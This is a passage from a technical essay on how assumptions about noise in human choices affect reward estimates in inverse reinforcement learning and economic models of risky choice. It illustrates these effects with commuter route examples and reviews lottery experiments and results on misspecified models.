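Rawat and Rust call the pattern under hard values *label bias*: paths with fewer branches get higher probabilities even when the total rewards are equal. Soft values avoid it because every state's value includes all the branches that follow. With β = 1, the probability of an action is $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. If moves are certain and there is no discounting, $Q(s_t,a_t) = R_t + V(s_{t+1})$. When we multiply the probabilities along a route, the intermediate values cancel and leave

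$$P(\text{route}) = \exp\Big(\sum_t R_t - V(s_0)\Big).$$

Routes with equal total rewards are then equally likely, no matter how many junctions they contain. A commuter who drew an independent Gumbel shock for each complete route before leaving work would choose routes with the same probabilities.

This is a bias only if the soft model is right. If the commuter really makes an independent error at each junction, one half is the correct probability for the bypass. The soft model also has its own problem with branches. If the three exits are three lanes of one street, a change of taste would hardly favour one lane over another, so the commuter gains almost nothing from having all three. A soft estimator that lists them as separate actions still adds ln 3, so an analyst could change the estimated reward just by drawing the map in more detail. The same problem arose with the pony and the two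 bicycles, but here the duplicates distort a choice the agent makes before reaching them.

### Why trajectory-level entropy favours risk

Two years before the causal version, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model that assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Where moves are certain, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as in the formula for routes above. Where chance plays a part, the model also multiplies by the transition probabilities:

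$$P(\text{trajectory}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t R_t\Big)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose the motorway is clear on half of all mornings, when it is worth 2, and jammed on the other half, when it is worth −2. The side streets are always worth 0.5. The motorway's average is 0, so the soft Bellman equation gives it a probability of 38%. In the trajectory model the side streets have weight $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the motorway has weight

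$$\tfrac12 e^{2} + \tfrac12 e^{-2} \approx 3.76.$$

The motorway's probability is therefore 70%. The model takes the exponential before averaging, so the motorway's good outcome dominates the sum. The model also implies that 98% of the commuter's motorway trips are clear, as if the commuter had some control over the traffic.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) shows that this is equivalent to adding the logarithm of each transition probability to the agent's reward. According to Ziebart and colleagues, the problem is that later states influence earlier actions, even though an agent doesn't know how random events will turn out when it acts. Causal entropy avoids this by counting only the uncertainty in the agent's choices, given the past.

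The effect on a reward estimate can be large. Suppose the commuter follows the soft model and takes the motorway on 38% of mornings, and the analyst knows the worth of the side streets and the four-unit gap between a clear and a jammed motorway. An analyst using the trajectory model would then estimate the motorway's average worth at about −1.3 instead of 0. That model treats the commuter as risk-seeking, so the motorway's estimated worth must be lower to match how often the commuter takes it.

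### Fresh noise and persistent noise

So far the noise has been new at every step, but preferences may instead vary only from episode to episode or from person to person. A driver in a hurry is usually in a hurry for the whole trip, and someone who hates roundabouts probably hates them on every trip. Rawat and Rust call conditional independence a restrictive assumption that economists adopt for computational reasons. Some methods allow shocks to persist, but they require considerably more computation.

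Treating persistent differences between people as fresh noise in each choice overstates the evidence. Suppose an analyst records the routes of ten commuters on 100 evenings each. Seven always take the roundabout and three always take the bypass. The estimated log-odds in favour of the roundabout are ln(7/3), or 0.85. If all 1,000 choices were independent, the standard error would be 0.07. But the data contain only ten independent draws of taste, so the standard error is 0.69, and the data are compatible with no average preference.

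Suppose we compare two hypotheses, that 70% of commuters prefer the roundabout and that half do. Ten independent choices favour the first by a Bayes factor of about 2.3. A thousand favour it by that factor raised to the hundredth power, roughly $5 \times 10^{35}$, which would overwhelm almost any prior.

Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of all the observed actions in this way. They justify it by assuming that the expert's policy doesn't change with time or earlier observations. That assumption is reasonable for one expert who makes a new random error each time, but it fails for an expert whose taste varies between episodes and for a pool of experts with different tastes.

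In less extreme cases, survey statisticians use a standard approximation for the loss of information. If $N$ records come from people with $m$ choices each, and two choices by the same person have correlation ρ, the records are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 1 this gives 10 for the commuters above. Even with ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 records are worth only about 92.

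### Like-minded teachers

Persistent differences between people can also change which action looks best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies a group of teachers whose rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Teacher $i$ has weights $w_i = w^* + \eta_i$, where $w^*$ is common to all teachers and $\eta_i$ is a random perturbation drawn once for that teacher. Each teacher acts optimally by their own weights, and the aim is to find a policy that does well under $w^*$.

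Their first result is encouraging for any algorithm that reproduces the average feature totals of the demonstrations, such as the 2008 maximum entropy method. With enough teachers and long enough demonstrations, the algorithm's policy earns almost the same reward under $w^*$ as copying a randomly chosen teacher. This guarantee can require many teachers. Their formula gives about 53,000 for two features, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and a tolerance of one unit of total reward.

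Copying a random teacher can fall short of acting optimally. For Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation $\sigma$, Noothigattu and colleagues show that the expected shortfall is at most proportional to $d\sigma$, where $d$ is the number of features. In the worst case the shortfall is that large, and adding teachers doesn't remove it.

A cleverer algorithm cannot always do better either. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem with a single state in which two common rewards with different best actions lead to the same distribution of choices, so no algorithm could tell them apart, even with unlimited data. They write that the result surprised them and that they had spent significant effort trying to prove the opposite.

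Their experiments use a simpler example in which the best option can be the least chosen. Translated to roads, a balanced route scores 1 for speed and 1 for scenery, a fast route scores 2 for speed and −δ for scenery, and a scenic route scores −δ for speed and 2 for scenery. The common weights are both 1, so the balanced route is best, with a reward of 2 against 2 − δ for each of the others. But a person who cares a little more about speed than scenery may prefer the fast route, and one who cares a little more about scenery may prefer the scenic route. With δ = 0.25 and perturbations of standard deviation 1, only about 13% of people choose the balanced route, and about 44% choose each of the others. A Boltzmann estimator with β = 1 and a separate reward for each route would place the balanced route 1.2 units below the others, although it is 0.25 above them under the common reward.

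An estimator built on the right noise model can avoid this. Noothigattu and colleagues assumed Gaussian perturbations and searched for the common weights that best reproduced the observed shares. With 500 simulated teachers, they recovered the best option in essentially every run over a wide range of settings, including some where few teachers chose it. Choosing the most popular option failed in those settings. Their method's success depends on knowing both the features and the form of the perturbations, which analysts of real behaviour rarely know.

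### Data that could separate the models

If the rewards are unrestricted, an analyst can't distinguish soft from hard values by collecting more records of the same commute. For any set of choice probabilities that are all above zero, some reward function reproduces them under hard values and another reproduces them under soft values. The analyst needs to either restrict the rewards, for example by assuming that each minute of travel lowers the reward by the same amount on every road, or observe behaviour in more than one environment.

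Changing the number of later options gives the most direct evidence. As in the roadworks example, a closure that the commuter knows about before leaving work should make the roundabout less popular under independent taste shocks but not under errors. With taste shocks, about 60 evenings under each condition would make the drop roughly three times its standard error. If closing the exits changes nothing, the noise may consist of errors, or the commuter's taste shocks may be the same for all three exits, as with the lanes of one street. A smaller drop than predicted would suggest that the shocks are partly shared.

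Observing repeated visits to the same junction helps show whether noise persists across a person's choices or is drawn anew each time. If one person makes the same choice on many visits, while other people consistently choose differently, the variation lies between people. If the noise were drawn anew each time, one person's choices would vary as much as those of the whole group.

Correlation between choices within an episode provides a further check. Under Rust's assumptions, earlier choices don't help predict later ones once the current state is known. If drivers who take quiet streets early in a trip also favour them later, something missing from the state persists, perhaps a taste for quiet streets or unrecorded heavy rain. Tiredness could also make errors more common throughout a trip, so correlation alone doesn't show whether the noise is in preferences or actions. The direction of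 the departures may be more informative, because a driver with a taste for quiet streets would tend towards them at every junction, while a tired driver's mistakes would presumably be more scattered.

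## What do people's choices under risk show about where the noise lies?

Economists have looked for the source of noise by studying how people choose between lotteries. The experimenter sets every payoff and probability, can repeat a choice several times, and can change the alternatives one at a time. Economists usually want to estimate a single number, the person's aversion to risk, which stands in for the whole reward function.

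A common measure is *constant relative risk aversion* (CRRA). A person with coefficient $r$ gets utility

$$u_r(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r} \quad (r \neq 1), \qquad u_1(x) = \ln x$$

from a payoff of $x$, and prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. At $r = 0$ only the average payoff matters. As $r$ rises, bad outcomes count for more. Suppose the choice is between a sure £4 and a gamble with an even chance of £1 or £10. The gamble pays £5.50 on average, so a person with $r = 0$ prefers it. People with $r$ above about 0.64 prefer the sure £4.

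Three models explain why the same person might choose differently on different days:

- In the *Fechner model*, named after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, $r$ is fixed and an independent error affects the expected utility of each lottery. The probability of the safe choice is $F\big(\beta\,[EU_r(\text{safe}) - EU_r(\text{gamble})]\big)$, where $F$ is a cumulative distribution function. If $F$ is logistic, this is Boltzmann choice over expected utilities.
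- In the *random preference* (or random parameter) model, the person draws a new $r + \varepsilon$ for each choice and applies it without error. The probability of the safe choice is $\Pr(r + \varepsilon > 0.64)$.
- In the *tremble model*, where τ is again the rate of random picks, the probability of the safe choice is τ/2 for anyone with $r$ below 0.64 and 1 − τ/2 for anyone above it.

A random $r$ is preference noise, and a tremble is action noise. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) point out in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making Under Risk* that the Fechner error could be either.

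### More risk aversion, fewer safe choices

Under the Fechner model, more risk-averse people choose the sure £4 more often, as one would expect, but only up to a point. The table shows the probability of the safe choice when unit logistic noise is added either to the difference in expected utility or to $r$.

| $r$ | Utility advantage of the sure £4 | Safe choice, noise added to utility | Safe choice, noise added to $r$ |
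|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.50 | 0.182 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.558 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.574 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.221 | 0.555 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.514 | 1.000 |

The reversal comes from the scale of the utility function. Going from £1 to £10 raises utility by 9 units at $r = 0$, 2.3 at $r = 1$ and only 0.5 at $r = 3$. The noise stays the same size, so it becomes larger relative to the differences in utility as $r$ rises. The model therefore predicts that a very risk-averse person will choose almost at random, even though that person strongly prefers the sure £4.

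This causes two problems for an estimator. First, someone who takes the sure £4 on 55.8% of occasions could have $r = 1$ or $r \approx 2.8$, and repeating the same choice more times would not show which. Second, the predicted share of safe choices peaks at 57.9%, near $r = 1.6$. An estimator that holds the noise at one unit therefore reports $r = 1.6$ both for a person who takes the sure £4 on 80% of occasions and for one who always takes it. If the noise is in $r$, the share of safe choices always rises with $r$, and a share of 80% implies $r \approx 2.0$.

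Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, proved that this happens for every pair of gambles in which less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. The core of the proof is that when all payoffs are at least one unit, both expected utilities approach zero as $r$ grows, so the difference between them does too. The safe option's advantage is positive for some values of $r$, so it must fall at some point as $r$ increases further. The argument works for any independent, identically distributed errors, and also for *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), the other common utility function.

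They also showed that noise in $r$ never produces a reversal. If a given draw of the noise leads a less risk-averse person to choose the safe option, the same draw leads a more risk-averse person to choose it too.

In the Fechner model, larger payoffs move the turning point down towards the value of $r$ at which the two options tie. Even recording the same payoffs in pence instead of pounds lowers it, from $r \approx 1.6$ to $r \approx 0.8$, because the change multiplies every utility difference by $100^{1-r}$. A different β can absorb this factor for one person, but a shared β can't absorb it for several people with different $r$, because the factor differs between them.

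### Should the safe choice always become more likely?

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of this criticism but argue that it goes too far. Suppose two lotteries have the same chance of paying 4. Otherwise, the safer one pays 10, and the riskier one pays 9 or 12 with equal probability. Under CRRA, people with $r$ above 4.91 prefer the safer lottery. But an extremely risk-averse person is nearly indifferent, because they consider almost nothing but the worst outcome, which is 4 in both. By Keffert and Schweizer's measure, the preference for the safer lottery is strongest at $r = 6$ and weakens after that. They see no reason why a noise model should make the safer choice more and more frequent as people care less about the difference.

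Their measure is a premium, the amount of money one would have to add to the less attractive lottery to make it as good as the other. They require the probability of the safe choice to rise with risk aversion only for pairs in which this premium also rises. The premium always rises when one option is a sure payoff, so the reversal in the table is also a fault by their standard.

They also propose a model that passes their test by adding noise to the premium instead of to expected utility. For the sure £4 and the gamble, the premium in favour of the safe option is −£1.50 at $r = 0$, £0.52 at $r = 1$, £1.42 at $r = 2$ and £1.91 at $r = 3$. With logistic noise with a scale of £1, the probabilities of the safe choice are 0.18, 0.63, 0.81 and 0.87. So the reversal doesn't show that the noise must lie in $r$, because noise added to values can also pass the test, provided the values are on a scale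 that means the same thing for everyone.

For CARA utility, this model is the same as one economists already use, which adds noise to each lottery's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that the person finds as good as the lottery. For CRRA utility, adding noise to certainty equivalents can fail even the weaker test.

Another reply is to let the amount of noise differ between people. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that this doesn't solve the problem for CRRA or CARA expected utilities. In its example, Anne is more risk-averse ($r = 0.8$) than Bob ($r = 0.3$), and her choices are less noisy, with an error variance of 0.5 compared with his 1. They each choose between a sure $8 and an even chance of $4 or $12. Anne takes the safe option 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If all the payoffs triple, Anne takes it 62% of the time and Bob 65%.

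Tripling the payoffs multiplies a utility difference by $3^{1-r}$, which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob. Bob's preference for the safe option therefore becomes stronger than Anne's, relative to the noise. At high enough stakes, this happens whatever their noise levels. An analyst who saw only the higher-stakes choices could conclude that Bob was more tolerant of risk than Anne, although he had chosen the safe option more often.

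Letting noise vary from one choice to another doesn't remove the reversals either, as long as similar choices have similar amounts of noise. Sung and Wincelberg trace the problem to the ratio of the two people's curvatures, $u_B''(x)/u_A''(x)$, where A is the more risk-averse. If this ratio has no upper limit, some pair of lotteries will produce a reversal. For two CRRA functions, the ratio grows in proportion to $x^{r_A - r_B}$, so it has no upper limit. They recommend other utility functions that can avoid reversals, such as mixtures of two CRRA functions. Even with these functions, a reversal can occur if the more risk-averse person is much noisier than the other.

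### Choices that no preference explains

Random preference models also have a weakness, which is that they give zero probability to choosing a dominated lottery. One lottery *dominates* another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. A sure £10, for example, dominates a 90% chance of £10. Everyone who likes money prefers the sure £10, whatever their $r$, so varying $r$ never produces the other choice. A random value of time had the same problem with a slower route that had no other advantage.

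The Fechner model has the opposite problem. If utility equals money and β = 1, it predicts that people will pick the 90% chance over the sure £10 about 27% of the time. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, offered people this choice, and very few picked the 90% chance. They report that earlier experiments also found far fewer such choices than the Fechner model implies, at least where the dominance is easy to see.

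The usual remedy is to combine a random $r$ with a tremble. Apesteguia and Ballester let people reverse their intended choice with a small fixed probability, which they estimated at about 5% in data from Denmark. The tremble doesn't change the ordering of people by risk aversion. However, Sung and Wincelberg note that it may have to account for many choices. Every risk-averse person prefers a sure $8 to an even chance of $4 or $12, so if a person can draw only positive values of $r$, every choice of the gamble must be a tremble.

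### Experiments that compare the models

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared all three noise models using two samples of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices between pairs of lotteries. They combined each noise model with expected utility and with rank-dependent theory, which lets people overweight or underweight probabilities depending on how good the outcome is. The best-fitting combination was rank-dependent theory with random preferences and a tremble, which includes both preference noise and action noise.

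Trembles became rarer as people gained experience, which we would expect if they are mistakes. A good fit is weaker evidence about where the rest of the noise lies, because a random $r$ may only be a convenient description of some other process.

Butler and colleagues tested one assumption of the Fechner model more directly. In the basic version, the error attached to a lottery doesn't depend on the alternative. Some lotteries may have larger errors than others, but if lottery A is noisier than lottery B, it should be noisier whichever third lottery the two are each compared with.

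The share of people choosing a lottery falls as the alternative improves, and a more gradual fall indicates noisier choices. With little noise, nearly everyone switches at about the same point.

In the experiment, 138 participants each made 52 decisions. A long shot gave a 25% chance of £40, and a safer bet gave either a 90% or a 65% chance of £10, depending on the group. Participants compared each bet with sure sums of £4, £6, £8 and £10, and with chances of 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of winning £60. They made each of these comparisons three times, and the experimenters paid them according to one randomly selected decision.

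The long shot looked noisier than the safer bet when the two were compared with sure sums, because its share of choices fell more slowly. The safer bet looked noisier when they were compared with the chances of £60. The basic Fechner model can't explain both results. In the two groups, 72% and 74% of individual participants showed the predicted shift between the two sets of comparisons, while 13% and 15% showed the opposite shift.

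A taste for risk that varies randomly produces this pattern. Suppose a person's utility from £$x$ is $x^{\alpha}$, and α varies from 0.5 on a cautious day to 1.5 on a bold one. The table shows the sure sum and the chance of winning £60 that the person would value as much as each bet.

| Bet | Equivalent sure sum, α from 0.5 to 1.5 | Equivalent chance of £60, α from 0.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of £40 | £2.50 to £15.90 | 20% to 14% |
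| 65% chance of £10 | £4.20 to £7.50 | 27% to 4% |

The person's mood greatly changes the long shot's worth in sure money, but only slightly changes its worth in terms of another long shot. The safer bet's worth changes only slightly in sure money, but greatly in terms of a long shot. Butler and colleagues reproduced the main features of their data with a family of 20 such utility functions.

They could also reproduce them with a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy, which keeps the person's preferences fixed but makes the errors depend on both lotteries together. The results therefore count against independent errors of a fixed size for each lottery, including Boltzmann choice over expected utilities with a single β, but they don't establish that the noise lies in preferences. Butler and colleagues report that earlier work by Loomes and Sugden also found a tremble alone, meaning an error rate unrelated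 to the features of the choice, to be inadequate in most circumstances.

### How much the estimates change

Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment in which Steffen Andersen and colleagues had asked 253 Danish adults to choose between pairs of gambles. In one set, the safer gamble paid 2,000 or 1,600 kroner and the riskier one 3,850 or 100, with the same probability of the higher payoff in both. From 7,928 choices, the model with noise added to utility gave an average $r$ of 0.66, and the model with a random $r$ gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse fifth of the participants, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. The participants' true $r$ is unknown, but the theory predicts both the direction of the gap and its widening with risk aversion.

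The gap was much larger when Apesteguia and Ballester fixed each model's noise at the level estimated for the full sample. The estimate for the most risk-averse fifth was then 0.71 under the Fechner model, hardly above the average for everyone, and 1.92 under the random preference model. Keffert and Schweizer found something similar when they estimated $r$ for each person in data from the same experiment. The Fechner model's estimates fell within a narrow range when everyone shared one noise level, but mostly agreed with those from other models when each person had their own. Using one β for everybody may therefore hide real differences in what people want, though giving each person a separate β doesn't guarantee good predictions at other stakes.

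Sometimes the choice of noise model makes no practical difference. The Danish participants also chose between smaller payments sooner and larger payments later, and their estimated annual discount rate was about 27% under both models. The Fechner model can produce reversals for such choices too, but in this experiment only at discount rates of 425% a year or more.

Drichoutis and Lusk obtained much less stable results from a smaller experiment. They gave 100 Greek students a standard list of ten lottery choices at two payoff levels and dropped 16 who failed a comprehension test. Across their specifications, the estimated $r$ ranged from −0.63 (strongly risk-seeking) to 0.69 (clearly risk-averse).

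The shape of the error distribution affected the estimates much less than the scaling of the noise did. With a single theory of choice and noise of a constant size, the estimates were between 0.64 and 0.68 whether the errors were normal or logistic. An approach called *contextual utility* instead scales the noise to the range of utilities in each pair of lotteries. Under rank-dependent theory, this moved the estimated $r$ from a value that indicated clear risk aversion to about zero.

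They also fitted a mixture in which some choices follow expected utility and the rest follow rank-dependent theory. The estimated share following expected utility was 14% with normal errors and 85% with logistic errors. Normal and logistic curves are very similar, so this reversal probably arose because 84 people's choices were too little data to estimate so many parameters reliably. It is therefore probably weak evidence about the noise.

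In *Does the Stochastic Specification Matter?*, Mari (2017) found a case in which the estimated preference hardly depends on the noise model. In her simulations, a person divides tokens between two possible events, and each token pays out only if its event occurs. She generated data under five noise models. Some added errors to the chosen allocation (action noise), and others drew a new $r$ for each problem. She then fitted all five models to each kind of data, with 1,000 simulated people for each setting.

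Whichever model she fitted, nearly all the average estimates of $r$ lay between 0.49 and 0.51 when the true value was 0.5, and between 1.48 and 1.52 when it was 1.5. But when she fitted the wrong model, the estimated amount of noise was often far from the true amount. The best-fitting model was the true one in 21 of 40 cases with 41 problems per person, and in 35 of 40 with 162 problems.

The type of response probably explains the contrast with lottery choices. An allocation changes smoothly with $r$, so the centre of a person's allocations reveals $r$ almost regardless of how they scatter around it. A choice between two lotteries shows only which one the person prefers, so an analyst has to infer how strong the preference is from how often the person makes the less common choice, and that inference depends on the noise model. The noise in the allocations was also small, with a standard deviation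 of only 4% of the tokens in some of the settings with added normal errors.

### Noise in working out the answer

A person may have stable preferences and carry out their choices accurately but still make mistakes in working out which option is best. The review *Noise in Cognition* (2025) calls this *computational noise* and distinguishes it from noise in the senses and in the response. Lottery experiments can't easily separate it from changes in preference, because only the participants know what they prefer. Psychologists have studied it with tasks that have a correct answer.

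In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) showed people a quick sequence of 2 to 16 cards, each with a tilted pattern. All the cards in a sequence came from one of two or three decks, which favoured different tilts, and the participants had to say which deck. A perfect reasoner would add up the evidence from every card and pick the deck with the highest total.

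The number of cards makes it possible to tell the sources of noise apart. Suppose each card adds an independent error with variance $\sigma_{\text{card}}^2$ to the running total, and the final selection adds a single error with variance $\sigma_{\text{select}}^2$. After $n$ cards the total variance is

$$n\,\sigma_{\text{card}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{select}}^2.$$

The noise grew almost in proportion to the number of cards. If it had come from selecting an answer, it would have been the same after 16 cards as after two.

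Misperceiving the tilts would also add noise with every card. To test whether this explained the errors, Drugowitsch and colleagues ran a second experiment in which participants sometimes had to judge only the last card. Their threshold for distinguishing tilts was about 2.4 degrees, but it would have had to be about 21 degrees for misperception to explain their errors with whole sequences.

These are the shares of the variability that a model with all three sources assigned to each:

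| Source of noise | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the cards | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Inference from the cards | 88.7% | 96.1% |
| Selecting the answer | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Some of the errors in inference could be consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to recent cards. To separate these from random error, a third experiment repeated the same sequences without telling the participants, since a consistent bias would lead to the same answer each time. About a third of the departures from perfect reasoning came from biases, and about two thirds were random.

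An analyst who fitted a Boltzmann model to these answers would attribute all of this noise to the final choice, so the fitted β would depend on the difficulty of the problem. If all the noise arises card by card, its standard deviation grows with the square root of $n$, and the β that fits sequences of 16 cards is about 35% of the β that fits sequences of two. Using the same β for both would make people appear to care less about being right in longer sequences.

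The task doesn't measure how much people's tastes vary, since everyone had the same goal. But the same kind of error could well occur when someone works out the value of a gamble. They would then want the analyst to treat the error as a mistake, even though it arose before they chose.

Similar results come from experiments in which people learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward. They sometimes pick the option that has given lower rewards so far, and psychologists had usually attributed this to deliberate exploration or randomness in the choice. In models that also allow for random errors in learning, those errors account for most of these choices.

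The balance between learning noise and choice noise can change with the situation. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) estimated the two separately under three conditions. When rewards were more volatile, people's choices became more variable but their learning became more precise. A single β fitted to all the behaviour would combine these opposite changes.

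People may also be unaware of their own computational noise. In six experiments, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019, *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*) asked observers to judge the average tilt of several patterns. The researchers concluded that people allow for the noise in what they see but not for the noise they add when combining that information. If this is also true of planning, people would value their future options as though they were going to choose perfectly, which is what hard Q-values assume. This is only weak support for using hard values, though, because judging tilted patterns is very different from planning a journey.

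## When does a wrong noise model distort the estimated reward?

With unlimited data, a maximum-likelihood estimator settles on the reward whose predicted behaviour comes closest to the agent's actual behaviour, even if its noise model is wrong. The econometrician Halbert White gave the standard proof in 1982. "Closest" here refers to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $p(a \mid s)$, and the noise model predicts $\pi_R(a \mid s)$ for a reward $R$, the divergence in that state is

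$$D(p \,\|\, \pi_R) = \sum_a p(a \mid s) \ln \frac{p(a \mid s)}{\pi_R(a \mid s)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's predicted choice probabilities from the agent's actual ones is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. As the data grow, the average log-likelihood per choice approaches a constant minus this divergence, averaged over the states in the data. The reward with the highest likelihood is therefore the one with the lowest average divergence, called the *pseudo-true reward*. If the noise model is wrong, the pseudo-true reward may differ from the true one, and more data will only bring the estimate closer to the pseudo-true reward.

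A wrong noise model can fit the choices perfectly and still give the wrong reward. The Boltzmann model fitted to the trembling commuter's three routes had zero divergence, but its estimated reward gaps were wrong. If the analyst restricts the form of the reward, there may be no perfect fit, and the pseudo-true reward then depends on which choices are in the data.

Suppose a commuter takes the faster of two routes 90% of the time, regardless of how much faster it is. An analyst assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 and estimates a single number, the value of a minute saved.

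| Choices in the data | Estimated worth of a minute |
|---|---|
| The faster route always saves one minute | 2.20 |
| The faster route always saves five minutes | 0.44 |
| An equal mix of both | 0.59 |

The five-minute choices dominate the mixed estimate. If a minute were worth 2.20, the model would predict a five-minute mistake about once in 59,000 choices, but the commuter makes one in every ten. The logarithm penalises that mismatch heavily, so the estimator lowers the worth of a minute to make such mistakes less improbable. The analyst could notice the problem here, because the fitted model predicts the faster route 64% of the time for one-minute differences and 95% for five-minute differences, while the commuter takes it 90% of the time for both.

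### What mistakes reveal about intensity

Boltzmann errors reveal the strength of an agent's preferences as well as their order. Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise don't have this property.

A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between them when each is guaranteed, but not when chance is involved. Suppose a commuter likes the river road best, then the ring road, then the high street. When only two routes are open, the commuter picks the ring road over the river road 10% of the time, and the high street over the river road 1% of the time. The commuter may also have to choose between taking the ring road for certain and setting out for the river road with some risk of a diversion onto the high street. Predicting that choice requires two differences in reward, one between the river road and the ring road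 and the other between the river road and the high street. The prediction depends on the ratio of these differences, and the ratio estimated from the percentages depends on the assumed error distribution.

| Assumed distribution of the difference in errors | Gap, river road to ring road | Gap, river road to high street | Highest acceptable risk of the high street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Boltzmann choice) | 2.20 | 4.60 | 48% |
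| Normal | 1.28 | 2.33 | 55% |
| Cauchy (very large errors are fairly common) | 3.08 | 31.8 | 10% |

All three distributions fit the two frequencies exactly. Their shape matters most when mistakes are rare. If the two mistake rates were 40% and 30% instead of 10% and 1%, the acceptable risks would be 48%, 48% and 45%.

### A wrong β

A wrong β only rescales the estimated reward, so it doesn't change which of two policies is better. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for any wrong β, and show that a wrong entropy weight has the same effect in a maximum causal entropy estimator.

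This works only if the scale of the reward is free to vary. When the analyst fixed the value of a minute at one unit, that also fixed the scale.

The true β must also be the same in every state. Suppose the commuter chooses between two routes every morning and two others every evening, and the better route's reward is higher by 1 in both cases. The commuter is alert in the morning (β = 2) and tired in the evening (β = 0.5), and so takes the better route on 88% of mornings and 62% of evenings. If β is assumed to be 1 throughout, the estimated reward gaps are 2 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening, so the morning choice appears to matter four times as much as the evening one, although they matter equally.

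This can lead to bad decisions. If the true reward gaps are 1 in the morning and 1.5 in the evening, the estimates are 2 and 0.75. A city that had to close one of the better routes and wanted to harm this commuter as little as possible would close the evening route, which would do more harm than closing the morning one.

β probably does vary from one choice to another in practice, as the card experiments by Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest.

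Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether an estimated reward is good enough. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They prove that an estimator meets a given standard exactly when the agent behaves as the assumed model would under some reward equivalent to the true one by that standard.

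A Boltzmann estimator with hard values therefore still ranks all policies correctly if the agent is a Boltzmann chooser with a different β that is the same in every state, but not if the agent departs from the model in any other way. It finds the optimal policy whenever the agent's most frequent action in each state is the best one, so it finds the trembling commuter's best route despite getting the gaps wrong. It fails on the like-minded teachers because most of them avoided the route that was best under their common reward.

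### A wrong error distribution

The wrong error distribution can also be harmless if the options' features meet a certain condition. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with true weights $w^*$, and let $x$ be the difference in features between two options, so that the choice $y$ depends on $x$ only through $w^* \cdot x$. The condition is that, for any other weights $w$, the average of $w \cdot x$ at a given value of $w^* \cdot x$ is proportional to $w^* \cdot x$. Normally distributed feature differences with mean zero satisfy this.

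The analyst fits a logistic or normal error model by minimising a loss $\ell$, the negative log-likelihood, which is a convex function of $w \cdot x$. By Jensen's inequality, replacing $w \cdot x$ with its conditional average can't increase the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot x,\, y)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k\, w^* \cdot x,\, y)\big] \quad \text{for some number } k.$$

Some multiple of the true weights therefore fits at least as well as any other weights. The estimator gets the ratios between the weights right, though not their scale, provided the agent picks the better option more often than not. Paul Ruud published a result of this kind for discrete choice in 1983, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan published a more general one in 1989.

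The condition concerns the choices the agent faces, so data from the same agent can produce a good estimate in one data set and a bad one in another. Suppose a commuter values a minute saved at 3 and a traffic light avoided at 1, and takes the better of two routes 90% of the time, however large the difference in value. If the differences in minutes and lights are normally distributed around zero, a logistic model recovers the ratio of 3 to 1, even though it wrongly assumes that errors become rarer as the difference in value grows. Now suppose an experimenter follows the usually good practice of varying one feature at a time, and offers only pairs of routes that differ by one minute or by one light, but not both. The commuter takes the better route 90% of the time in both kinds of pair, so the model estimates both weights at 2.20, which gives no indication of the true ratio.

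Real features often violate the condition. For example, a route either has a toll or doesn't. The proof also covers only single decisions. In a sequence of decisions, the value of an action includes the value of the best action available later, so it is generally not a fixed weighted sum of features.

### A bound on the error

Few noise models are exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward estimate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging answer and one encouraging one. It describes the reward by a list of parameters θ and measures error as the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

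Their negative result covers continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, and whose most likely action in each recorded state is the one recorded. Yet the estimator's squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

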